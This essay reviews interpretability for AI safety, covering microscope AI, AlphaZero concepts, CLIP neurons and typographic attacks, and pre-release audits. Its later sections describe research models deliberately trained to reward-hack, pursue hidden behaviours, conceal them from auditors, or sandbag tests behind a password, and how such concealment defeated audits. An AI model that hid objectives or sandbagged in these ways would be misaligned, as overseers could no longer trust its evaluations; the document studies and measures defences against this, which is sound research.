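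Steven Byrnes attributed the safety of microscope AI to the fact that the model does not predict the effects of its own outputs. Without such predictions, it can't plan to deceive anyone. Agents do need them, since a robot can't vacuum a floor without predicting what its motors will do. Byrnes therefore wanted people to build the reading tools separately, so that training never shaped what the tools would show. But he considered it an open question whether any training procedure is safe. He half-joked about training a model on encrypted data in an underground bunker, then cutting the power and digging the computer out. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious misaligned system might have left booby traps for its readers on the hard drive. A system that knew only an abstract game might be safer, but people couldn't use it to learn what causes Alzheimer's disease.

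For very capable models, Ofer and Byrnes have the stronger argument. Not deploying a model prevents the harm it would have done in use, but it could still cause harm during training or through the information people get by reading it. How serious this is depends on whether training a model to predict tends to give it aims that involve its readers, and nobody in the discussion had evidence on that. Hubinger's overview cites Paul Christiano's argument that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisation. But the argument relies on an idealised limit that no computer can reach, and Hubinger left open whether the problem would occur in practice.

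### Why Olah expected agents to win

Olah mostly agreed with Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and conceded that microscopes would probably not be competitive with agents. According to Hubinger's post, this was why Olah was mainly betting on the other three uses. But Olah objected that people in AI safety seemed to assume someone had to build agents. Two years later he told 80,000 Hours that a microscope was harder to achieve than an agent or an oracle and "probably less competitive in some sense". He preferred it on aesthetic grounds. He could imagine a future in which AI was safe and people were happy but no longer understood the world they lived in, and he found that sad.

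According to the post, developers might use microscopes anyway if interpretability tools became much better, or if machine learning researchers turned from agents towards understanding their models. Even if the field stayed as it was, the largest coalition of AI developers might have excellent tools and a strong lead over its nearest rival. It could then rely on microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to work out how to align agents. Interpretability researchers can improve the tools, but they have no say over who is ahead or by how much.

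The handicap also varies with the job. According to Hubinger's overview, keeping a person involved is a small handicap when there are only a few decisions and each matters a lot, as in running a company or directing AI research. Customers might pay extra to deal with a human decision-maker. A microscope can't provide fine motor control or help with small decisions that are too numerous to hire people for. For these jobs, it could at best give people the knowledge to build other systems safely.

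Hubinger was fairly confident that developers could train powerful predictive models competitively, since GPT-2 had already done well. He was much less sure how much effort it would take to extract what such models learn.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A microscope would be most valuable for reading networks that know more than people do, but these may be the hardest to read. Olah expected the concepts inside networks to become clearer as performance approached the human level, and then increasingly alien beyond it. He speculated that AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped that people could understand them with effort.

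In his review of the post, Filan proposed Go as a test. Players had already learned a good deal from the moves and evaluations of strong Go programs, such as which corner sequences favour which side. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from the programs' internals. He couldn't tell whether this was for lack of trying.

The best later evidence comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported in 2022 that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activations of the neural network that guides its search. Finding concepts in a network this way is necessary for a working microscope, but chess players already knew these ones.

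In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning, so the study used a trained agent as a microscope, as Olah's reader had suggested. AlphaZero's knowledge is limited to chess, so it is about as narrow and harmless as the game-playing system that Gurkenglas and Byrnes had discussed.

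The preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, explains the method in detail. The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that its search had considered. They then looked for a direction v in the activations of one layer such that

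v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the layer's activations t moves into the preferred and the worse continuation. In other words, the preferred line scores at least as high on the candidate concept all the way through. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, and they favoured directions that involve few neurons.

Most of these directions were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on positions it hadn't seen. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder for lack of novelty, keeping a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's activations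 on its own games than from its activations on human games. This measures novelty only indirectly, because a grandmaster may well understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

The researchers also needed evidence that such directions affect AlphaZero's play. When they strengthened the network's direction for a concept that people had already labelled, AlphaZero could solve more of the puzzles that call for that concept.

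One of the four grandmasters was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the other three between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of world chess. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages.

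| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Implied number of puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, out of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, out of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, out of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, out of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But almost half of the gain came from one player who had solved no puzzles at first, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before.

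One of the concepts combined improving your own pieces with restricting your opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn move weakens the shelter of Black's king, and in one line this makes a queen sacrifice work that would otherwise lose. The grandmaster called the move "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two out of four afterwards. The lesson failed to teach another concept, playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one of that concept's puzzles before the lesson missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards.

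Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. They also noticed that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in the second test but then played something else, which would make the scores underestimate what the grandmasters had learned. The human test also had no control group, which is a bigger problem. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared examples of a concept with random positions from AlphaZero's games. No grandmaster studied random positions, so some of the improvement may reflect a better general feel for how AlphaZero plays.

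The same gap makes it hard to say how much the internals contributed. The grandmasters saw only positions and AlphaZero's recommended moves, as players do when they study with any chess program. The researchers used the internals to choose which positions to show. Schut and colleagues also say that the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying, and describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". To show that reading the network made the difference, someone would have to teach a second group with equally hard AlphaZero puzzles chosen without using the internals.

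The study is still progress since Filan's review, because it starts from a network's internals and ends with some of the world's best players finding moves they had been missing. These players were unusually able to generalise from a handful of examples without an explanation. Chess also makes it fairly easy to check whether a new idea is good. A doctor who got a new theory of a disease from a network would need a clearer account of it than the grandmasters received, and then a clinical trial to test it.

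## Auditing a model before release and retraining it if it fails

The check that Hubinger described in 2019 requires less of interpretability than microscope AI does. Developers train a model, and auditors inspect it with all the interpretability tools they have to see what it learned. The developers release the model if they can accept what the auditors found, and otherwise discard it and train another. Retraining is like a mulligan in golf, where the other players let you retake a bad shot without counting it. The developers lose a training run, but the discarded model has done no harm in use.

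Hubinger's condition is that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools. This excludes deceptive alignment, the case in which developers would most want a second attempt. The 2019 claim is therefore only that audits would help against flaws that a model has no reason to hide.

Developers who audit throughout development, as Hubinger recommended, discard less work when they find a flaw in a small model. But Olah expected models to sometimes change their behaviour abruptly as they became more capable, so an early audit can't replace the final one.

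### Problems that nobody thought to test for

In his 2021 prompt for Open Philanthropy, Olah hoped that audits would catch safety problems that nobody had thought to test for. Running more of the existing tests doesn't reveal these problems, and the people who give a model feedback might not mark it down for them.

Known and unknown problems overlap. Developers may anticipate a problem, train against it and still not know whether they have done enough, because the model might fail only in a setting that the training didn't cover. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said that language models of the time would sometimes answer a question correctly when someone phrased it one way and wrongly in another context, although in some sense they had the right answer all along. He saw this as a small version of the larger worry that a capable system might be trying to accomplish something other than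 what people want.

The prompt uses social bias as a stand-in for safety problems in general because researchers could study bias in models that already existed. If auditors found a "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, they would probably conclude that the model is biased, without needing a test question about nurses. It would be much less clear what they had found if the neurons were polysemantic, for example if a neuron that responds to wheels, women and trees excited one that responds to cars, nurses and waterfalls.

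Olah's interest in unknown problems also explains why he distrusted the common practice of guessing what a network contains and then looking for it. This can work when auditors are checking for a known problem, but to find unknown ones they have to go through the network without knowing what to look for, which is far more work.

### What turned up inside CLIP

Olah's main evidence that this work can be useful was a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. CLIP has a vision side, which processes pictures, and a language side, which processes captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the vision side in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They examined neurons in its last convolutional layer using feature visualisations, the photographs that activated each neuron most, and the words that activated it most when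 shown to CLIP as pictures.

Many of these neurons respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Neuroscientists had earlier found a neuron in a human brain that responded in the same way to the actress Halle Berry. The team classified a sample of 50 neurons to see how much of the layer they could interpret. They could give a single meaning to 76% of the sample (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic but had parts that made sense, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6%.

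Olah told 80,000 Hours that CLIP had a neuron for almost every protected attribute in the United States. The article lists age, gender, religion, sexual orientation, disability, mental health, pregnancy and parental status. Race is represented less directly, by neurons for regions of the world that also respond to the people who live there. Machine learning researchers were already watching for gender and racial bias, but few would have thought to test whether a vision model treats parents differently. The team suggested that CLIP might do so when a child's drawing hangs in the background of a picture, but did not show that it does.

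Olah also said that geography took up about 5% of the last layer, which he would not have guessed in a hundred years. The figure depends on what counts as geography. For 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, the five words that most excited each neuron were all names of places, nationalities or currencies. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also counts neurons with a looser connection, such as one for Canada that responds to "hockey", and puts the share at about 4% on a fairly strict definition and up to 8% on a generous one.

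Goh and his co-authors called neurons like the one for pregnancy a warning sign, but having such a neuron doesn't make a model unfair. They pointed out that some might be useful. For example, CLIP's neuron for hate speech and sexual content might help it match a hateful picture with a caption that condemns it. Olah thought models should understand such content and respond to it well, much as adults teach children about racism instead of hiding it from them.

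Two other findings are closer to evidence of bias. One neuron responds to pictures of words such as "terrorism" and "attack", but also to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check whether the association was limited to that neuron, the team compared the whole layer's responses to different words. Among words that don't contain "terror", "Muslims" produced the response most similar to that for "terrorist". The team also calculated which vision neurons contribute most to matching a picture with a sentence such as "I feel pressured". A neuron for Asian culture contributed to "pressured", and one for overweight people contributed to "confident".

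This calculation simplifies how CLIP compares a picture with a caption, so the team tested it. They took the strongest neuron for each emotion, artificially raised its activation while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word improved. This is good evidence that the method works, but the test covered only the strongest neuron for each emotion, which may not be the one people would object to.

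The team labelled more than 400 images for a neuron associated with part of Africa, without seeing how strongly each image had activated it. The neuron fires most strongly for flags and country names. It fires at medium strength far more often, and then it seems to respond mostly to people's ethnicity. An auditor who looked only at the strongest examples would describe it as a geography neuron and miss the responses to ethnicity, which matter most for racial bias.

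The study supports Olah's claim that inspecting a network can raise concerns that nobody had listed. It also shows that the third step of an audit, deciding what to accept, can be harder than inspecting the model. A model that captions family photographs well probably has to recognise pregnancy, so auditors who rejected every model with a pregnancy neuron might never approve a good captioning model.

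OpenAI's handling of CLIP partly resembled the proposed check. The Decoder reported that the company was releasing RN50x4, the fairly small version at the centre of the study, partly to help it decide whether and how to release a more powerful one. Feature visualisation was one of the researchers' main tools, but they had trouble getting it to work on the largest CLIP models, which most needed an audit, and they didn't know why.

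### The apple with an "iPod" label

Because CLIP's neurons respond strongly to writing, Goh's team wondered whether a written label could fool it. When they put a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack, and it requires no programming or access to the model.

To find out how often such attacks succeed, they printed a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7% to 8% of each picture. They counted an attack as successful if it changed CLIP's first choice to the category the word named. Without the printing, CLIP classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly.

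| Printed text | Category it should trigger | How the team chose the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | Reading neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | Searching category names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Reading neurons | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Reading neurons | 36.4% |

The dollar signs are better evidence for interpretability than the more famous iPod label. The team found "iPod" by trying the names of ImageNet categories, which anyone with access to the model could have done. They chose the dollar signs because they had found a neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the words "price" and "cheap". It would be hard to guess without looking inside the model that adding dollar signs to a photograph of something else can make the model label it a piggy bank.

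The idea for the attacks may not have come entirely from studying neurons, either. According to the article's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks once the team knew that CLIP used text to classify images.

Olah valued the test because interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves. If a finding about the inside of a network lets them correctly predict its behaviour, they have better reason to believe the finding. Goh told Fortune (2021) that the work was perhaps evidence that networks are less incomprehensible than people had thought.

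The label test also shows that once auditors find an unknown problem, it becomes a known one that anyone can write a test for. Other researchers began testing CLIP with written labels the same month. *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) includes a visual pun on human ears and ears of corn, in which a written label swayed CLIP's answer.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Rob Wiblin asked Olah whether interpretability had ever made a system work better, or helped someone anticipate and prevent a failure. Olah said that people had used it to find things to worry about, but he didn't know of any case in which a finding had led to a fix. He had mixed feelings about this because he hoped that understanding networks would become a normal part of improving them, but he also liked that his work had generally not made models more capable. He thought that some people were overestimating the danger from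 written labels and that there might be a fairly easy solution.

Researchers have since developed the kind of fix that was missing in 2021. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) worked with openly available CLIP models of a different design. These models contain attention heads, which move information from one part of the picture to another. The researchers first trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations to find where in the model they could identify the object in the picture and where they could identify the written word. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the model.

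They then ranked the attention heads by how much each concentrates on the text in a picture, and went down the list switching heads off. They left a head on if removing it did not improve accuracy on pictures with false labels, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point. They switched off no more than 10.1% of the heads in any model. On a version of ImageNet with 100 categories and false labels, accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points.

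Hufe and colleagues also showed that these heads carry information about written text. Increasing the heads' attention to the text made CLIP follow false labels more often, and reducing it made CLIP follow them less often.

This partly answers Olah's admission, because the researchers found which components caused a flaw and used that knowledge to reduce it. But the flaw had been public for four years, so nobody needed an audit to discover it. Other researchers had already built defences by retraining parts of the model, and *Dyslexify* claims only to be competitive with those. The repaired models are also worse at reading text, so they suit jobs in which text matters little, such as classifying skin lesions. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) proposes another defence.

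Discarding the model and training another on the same data would not have helped OpenAI much here. Goh's team found neurons that respond to both pictures and words in CLIP models of every size they examined, so the new model would very probably also have learned to recognize written words. When a flaw follows from the data and the training objective, developers have to change one of these or repair the model.

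### Full understanding, and what to settle for without it

In the interview, Olah described several levels of success, starting with the most ambitious, in which people understand everything that happens inside a powerful system. They can then be confident that it is not lying to them or manipulating them, and that it is really trying to help.

Researchers in 2021 were very far from being able to do this. The largest circuit they had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. Olah considered this gap the main weakness of his approach. He was still more than 50% optimistic, though he added that he was probably "slightly delusionally optimistic".

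He had several reasons for hope. Networks often seemed to become easier to read as they improved. Regularities could also simplify the work. The rotated copies in the curve circuits made the analysis about 50 times simpler, and a similar saving would reduce a factor of two million to 40,000. And if the stakes were high enough, society could pay a thousand people to audit models systematically. He was less keen on having other AI systems do the audits, because that would combine two sets of immature ideas and add more ways to fail.

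If researchers can't fully understand a model, they might still understand one important part of it. Olah's example was social reasoning. Researchers could tell whether the model was being manipulative at a given moment without knowing how the rest of it works. He compared this to medicine, where a doctor who knows the problem is in the heart doesn't have to examine the foot. He thought CLIP's emotion neurons were an early sign to watch, because a system that can detect what people feel is closer to being able to manipulate them.

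The Open Philanthropy prompt describes a hypothetical success of this kind, in which researchers find that social reasoning takes up only 0.1% of a large language model and that any deliberate attempt to mislead people would show up there. In a model with 100 billion parameters, that slice would have 100 million parameters, or 2,000 times as many as the curve circuits. Showing that manipulation could not happen anywhere else would be harder, because researchers would need to know a good deal about the other 99.9%. This level therefore depends more on full understanding than it first appears to.

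The next level down is the mulligan, where auditors catch some problems with some probability but don't claim to catch every problem of any kind. Wiblin compared this to testing cars or drugs, where nobody expects zero failures, but said that people who expect AI to become superintelligent very quickly would not be reassured by auditors finding 80% of the problems. Olah replied that he still hoped to catch them all and was describing how interpretability could help in progressively worse situations. The only fallback he put below the mulligan was estimating how common safety problems are.

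### How much a pass is worth

How far a mulligan reduces the danger depends on three numbers. Let b be the share of training runs that produce a flawed model, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. A flawed model passes the audit with probability 1 − d and a sound one with probability 1 − f. The chance that a model is flawed although it has passed is then

P(flawed | passes) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

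Suppose, for illustration, that auditors catch 70% of flawed models and flag 5% of sound ones. The table shows the results of this audit for 1,000 models in an easy world, where b is 0.2, and in a hard world, where b is 0.9.

| Out of 1,000 models | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 200 | 900 |
| Flawed, but pass | 60 | 270 |
| Sound, and pass | 760 | 95 |
| Flawed share of those that pass | 7% | 74% |

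The auditors are equally good in both worlds, so a pass divides the odds that a model is flawed by about 3.2 in each. But those odds start at 1 to 4 in the easy world and 9 to 1 in the hard one. In the hard world, a pass lowers the risk of a flaw by 16 percentage points, slightly more than in the easy one, but about three out of four models that pass there are still flawed. To get the risk in the hard world down to 7%, auditors would have to catch about 99.2% of flawed models instead of 70%.

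Retraining until a model passes does not change the figures if the attempts are independent. If each model fails its audit with probability r, the developers release a flawed model on attempt k with probability r^(k − 1) · b(1 − d), because the first k − 1 models must fail and the next must be flawed but pass. Summing over all k gives b(1 − d)/(1 − r), which is the same formula as before because 1 − r is the chance of passing.

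Retraining after a failed audit can give developers a model to release, but it also gives flawed models more chances to pass. Developers who give up after one failed audit release a flawed model 6% of the time in the easy world and 27% of the time in the hard one. If they instead retrain until a model passes, these rates rise to 7% and 74%, so in the hard world retraining removes most of the protection that the first audit gave.

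The attempts may not be independent, however. Every CLIP model that Goh's team examined had a neuron for Australia, but only some had one for the United Kingdom, so chance seems to affect some features more than others. Retraining may remove a flaw that appears in only some runs. If every run produces the flaw, every retrained model will have it. In that case, if auditors miss the flaw 30% of the time and each miss is independent of the others, developers willing to train up to three models have about a two-in-three chance of ending up with a flawed one that passes.

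Reading a network has an advantage over a test that only reports a failure, because it may show developers what went wrong. They can then change the data or the objective instead of repeating the same training. In the hard world, a change that lowered b from 0.9 to 0.5 would reduce the risk after a pass from 74% to 24%. This works only if the change removes the flaw. If it only makes the flaw harder for the auditors to see, d falls. With a deceptive model, d could fall to f, and a pass would then leave the risk unchanged at 20% in the easy world and 90% in the hard one.

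Researchers can estimate d and f by planting flaws in models and asking auditors to find them, but they can't estimate b this way. A developer with one model and one clean audit therefore can't tell whether the remaining risk is closer to 7% or to 74%.

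## How often audits find the flaws that are there

To measure how often audits find flaws, researchers need models with flaws they already know about. OpenAI's Clarity team made some by hand for an auditing game. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes the game, in which one researcher modifies a network and an auditor has to work out exactly what changed. In the post's example, the modification makes a classifier label a dog together with a cat as "rifle".

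The auditor could use only interpretability tools and could not look at error cases (inputs that the modified network gets wrong). A few pictures of dogs and cats labelled "rifle" would have revealed the change, so a win would have shown only that the auditor had come across the right pictures. The team wanted methods that caught problems reliably, without having to "get lucky". Olah hoped that auditors who could find an opponent's changes would also get better at finding alignment problems that nobody had planted.

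The Clarity team does not seem to have published any results from the game. So when Olah said in 2021 that audits might catch problems with some probability, readers had no figure for that probability.

Researchers who revived the game for language models dropped the rule against error cases. Their auditors can question the model as much as they like, and the researchers measure what interpretability adds by comparing audits with and without it. This is closer to what a developer would do before a release, but auditors can now win without examining the network's internals.

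### A language model with a secret objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the game with human teams. The red team, which plants the flaw, trained a language model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this objective. Reward hacking means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores should measure. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams, which search for the flaw, found it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described what looks like the same exercise. He wrote that several blue teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

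Three of the four teams found the flaw, but this doesn't show how often audits would find flaws before a release. All four teams examined the same model, so the result shows how hard one flaw was to find. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, and the test included no sound model that they could have flagged by mistake.

People can't repeat an audit once they know the model's flaw, so Anthropic gave the job to an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task on its own. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the agent could chat with the flawed model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, these tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked the model for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water.

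A single run found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agents tended to stick to an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise which run was right.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. This is some of the better evidence that examining a model's internals helps an audit, but Anthropic acknowledged that it is weakened because the researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it. An outside auditor might also have no access to the training data.

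The same project included an agent that looks for problems by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. Another agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has already named. Its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Testing for a known behaviour is much easier than auditing a model for unknown ones, so the 88% is weak evidence of how often audits find unknown problems.

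### Fifty-six planted flaws

Testing on one flawed model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available language model. They automated nearly all of the work. Some of the 14 behaviours they chose, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

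The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had supposedly shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked. In a summary of the work, the team reported that models trained on demonstrations confessed on about 9% of prompts and models trained on documents on about 51%.

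The team then trained the models to conceal what they did, again in two ways. The weaker method trained a model on rewritten answers with the confession removed. The stronger method also penalised the original confessions, and cut the confession rate to 1% or 2%. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The team told it that its target had a planted behaviour. After an investigation of fixed length, it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 audits on each target model with each set of tools, or 896 audits per set. The agent could always chat with its target, and the table shows the results of adding one more tool.

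| Tool added to ordinary chat | Looks inside the model? | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI writing many prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a second AI writing many prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a second AI writing many openings | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second AI | No | 34.5–35.0% |
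| Transcripts from Petri, a separate automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model is given raw text to continue, without the formatting of a conversation. A model that has learned to hide a behaviour as an assistant may reveal it outside that role. For instance, one planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and none of the interpretability tools helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of models with the weaker concealment training.

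The team tried five tools that use the model's internals. Two of them, including the honesty tool in the table, were kinds of steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change how the model answers. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. A sparse autoencoder, which researchers developed to deal with superposition, is a second network that breaks a layer's activations down into a few active features out of a very large set. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

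Interpretability tools helped on the easiest targets. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the auditing agent's success rate averaged 46.9% with an interpretability tool and 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained on demonstrations and given the same concealment training, it was about 34% with or without a tool. With the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with interpretability tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and 3.8 on models trained on demonstrations.

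Interpretability may have done well in the 2025 game partly because of the model the auditors faced. *AuditBench* adopted that game's method of training models on documents, and the models trained this way are the ones on which examining the internals helped. The agents in *AuditBench* also had no tool for searching the training data, so the two studies measure different kinds of audit.

### Why good evidence did not always help

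Some tools did much better on particular behaviours than their averages suggest. One planted behaviour was scepticism about regulating AI. In a model with the weaker concealment training, the agent found it in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had picked out features for AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. The agent found the behaviour in 14 audits with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the tools that only vary the prompts, so finding this flaw did not require looking inside the model.

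Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the flaw. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool produces the right evidence but the auditor doesn't reach the right hypothesis.

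Some tools also led the agent to investigate flaws that didn't exist. When the agent used a tool that pushed a model's activations towards honesty, the model's output often included confessions to misbehaviour it had never shown. This is why the agent did worse with the honesty tool than with no tool.

A stronger auditor might close some of this gap, since Haiku 4.5 is not a strong model by the standards of late 2026. It did much better when a second AI wrote its prompts, and the team thought more capable agents might need less of this help. The tools were also limited, because the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle all worked on activations from 50 generic prompts. If a flaw becomes active only in a special context that none of those prompts provides, the activations may contain no trace of it.

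The tools in *AuditBench* depart from the case that Olah's team made because they read activations rather than weights. Weights are the same whatever input the network receives, so the team's circuits work on InceptionV1 could in principle reveal a response that no test had triggered. Reading activations, like ordinary testing, depends on somebody choosing the right inputs. Until somebody can read the weights of a large language model as the team read curve detectors, an audit of internals will depend partly on luck in choosing those inputs.

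The known features may also cover only a small part of a model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If those guesses are about right, an auditor who checked every known feature would have covered roughly 3% of the model's concepts. Amodei's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. On *AuditBench*, the best method of any kind, which did not use interpretability, found 58% of planted behaviours.

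With a 58% detection rate and no false alarms, passing an audit would divide the odds that a model is flawed by about 2.4. On the hardest models, those with demonstrations and the stronger concealment training, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools, and a pass would divide the odds by about 1.3. False alarms would make a pass even less informative. *AuditBench* cannot provide the false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted flaw. Wrong guesses are no substitute, because Llama had quirks of its own, and an agent that reported one was not necessarily mistaken.

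Repeating the audit helps less than the average suggests, because the successes are concentrated in certain flaws. With chat alone, the agent found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, so a second audit would rarely be needed. It found the scepticism about regulation once in 16 audits, and at that rate ten independent audits would all miss it more than half the time.

### An audit that flagged every sound model

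In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors sound models as well as flawed ones. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags may get too few.

The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. In the main game, the red team trained five models. Two were sandbaggers, which performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To prove that it had the ability, each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three did not sandbag, and could score no more than five points below the model they were trained from. The red team could add odd habits to any of the five models, such as switching languages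 or piling up double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

The blue team of three or four people received the five models, their test results and a weaker model they knew to be sound. To win outright, they had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any sound model was. They also had to back up their accusations with evidence a referee could follow.

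| Round | Working time | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game, with simpler models | 40 person-hours | Reading transcripts, prompting | Missed one of two sandbaggers |
| Main game, phase one | 160 person-hours | The same, and probes of the activations | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Main game, phase two | 80 person-hours | Training the models on up to 16 correct answers per test | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

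In phase one, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers but also flagged all three sound models, so the only model that passed the audit was a flawed one. Tossing a coin for each model would have done better on average in both phases.

Five models are too few to estimate a rate, and these were not random draws, because the red team built them to fool people. Even if they had been random, catching one sandbagger out of two would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, and three false alarms out of three would put the false-alarm rate at 29% or more. Taylor and colleagues likewise say that ten models, counting the trial, and one blue team are not enough for quantitative estimates. The game does show that a false-alarm rate can be high enough to ruin an audit, which games with only flawed models could not have shown.

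Reading transcripts and varying prompts failed because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate an actual weaker model, so their deliberate mistakes looked like genuine ones. These methods also failed because the odd habits made sound models look as if they were sandbagging.

Looking inside the models worked better, but not well enough. The blue team used linear probes to detect deception. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples, and here a higher sum was meant to indicate deception. On one sandbagger the probes correctly indicated deception across many tests, but they also gave false alarms on sound models because the double negatives affected their readings. The blue team had trouble deciding how high a reading had to be to count as deception, and relied too heavily on transcripts instead. In *AuditBench*, by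 contrast, clever prompting beat interpretability. The most likely reason for the difference is that the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model so closely that prompting could find little in their answers.

The most practical finding, from phase two, was that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test always restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Developers who want an accurate capability score may not need to detect sandbagging, because they can remove it by giving every model this brief training before measuring it. It is less clear that this would work on a model with its own reasons to underperform, since a simple password switch may be easier to undo.

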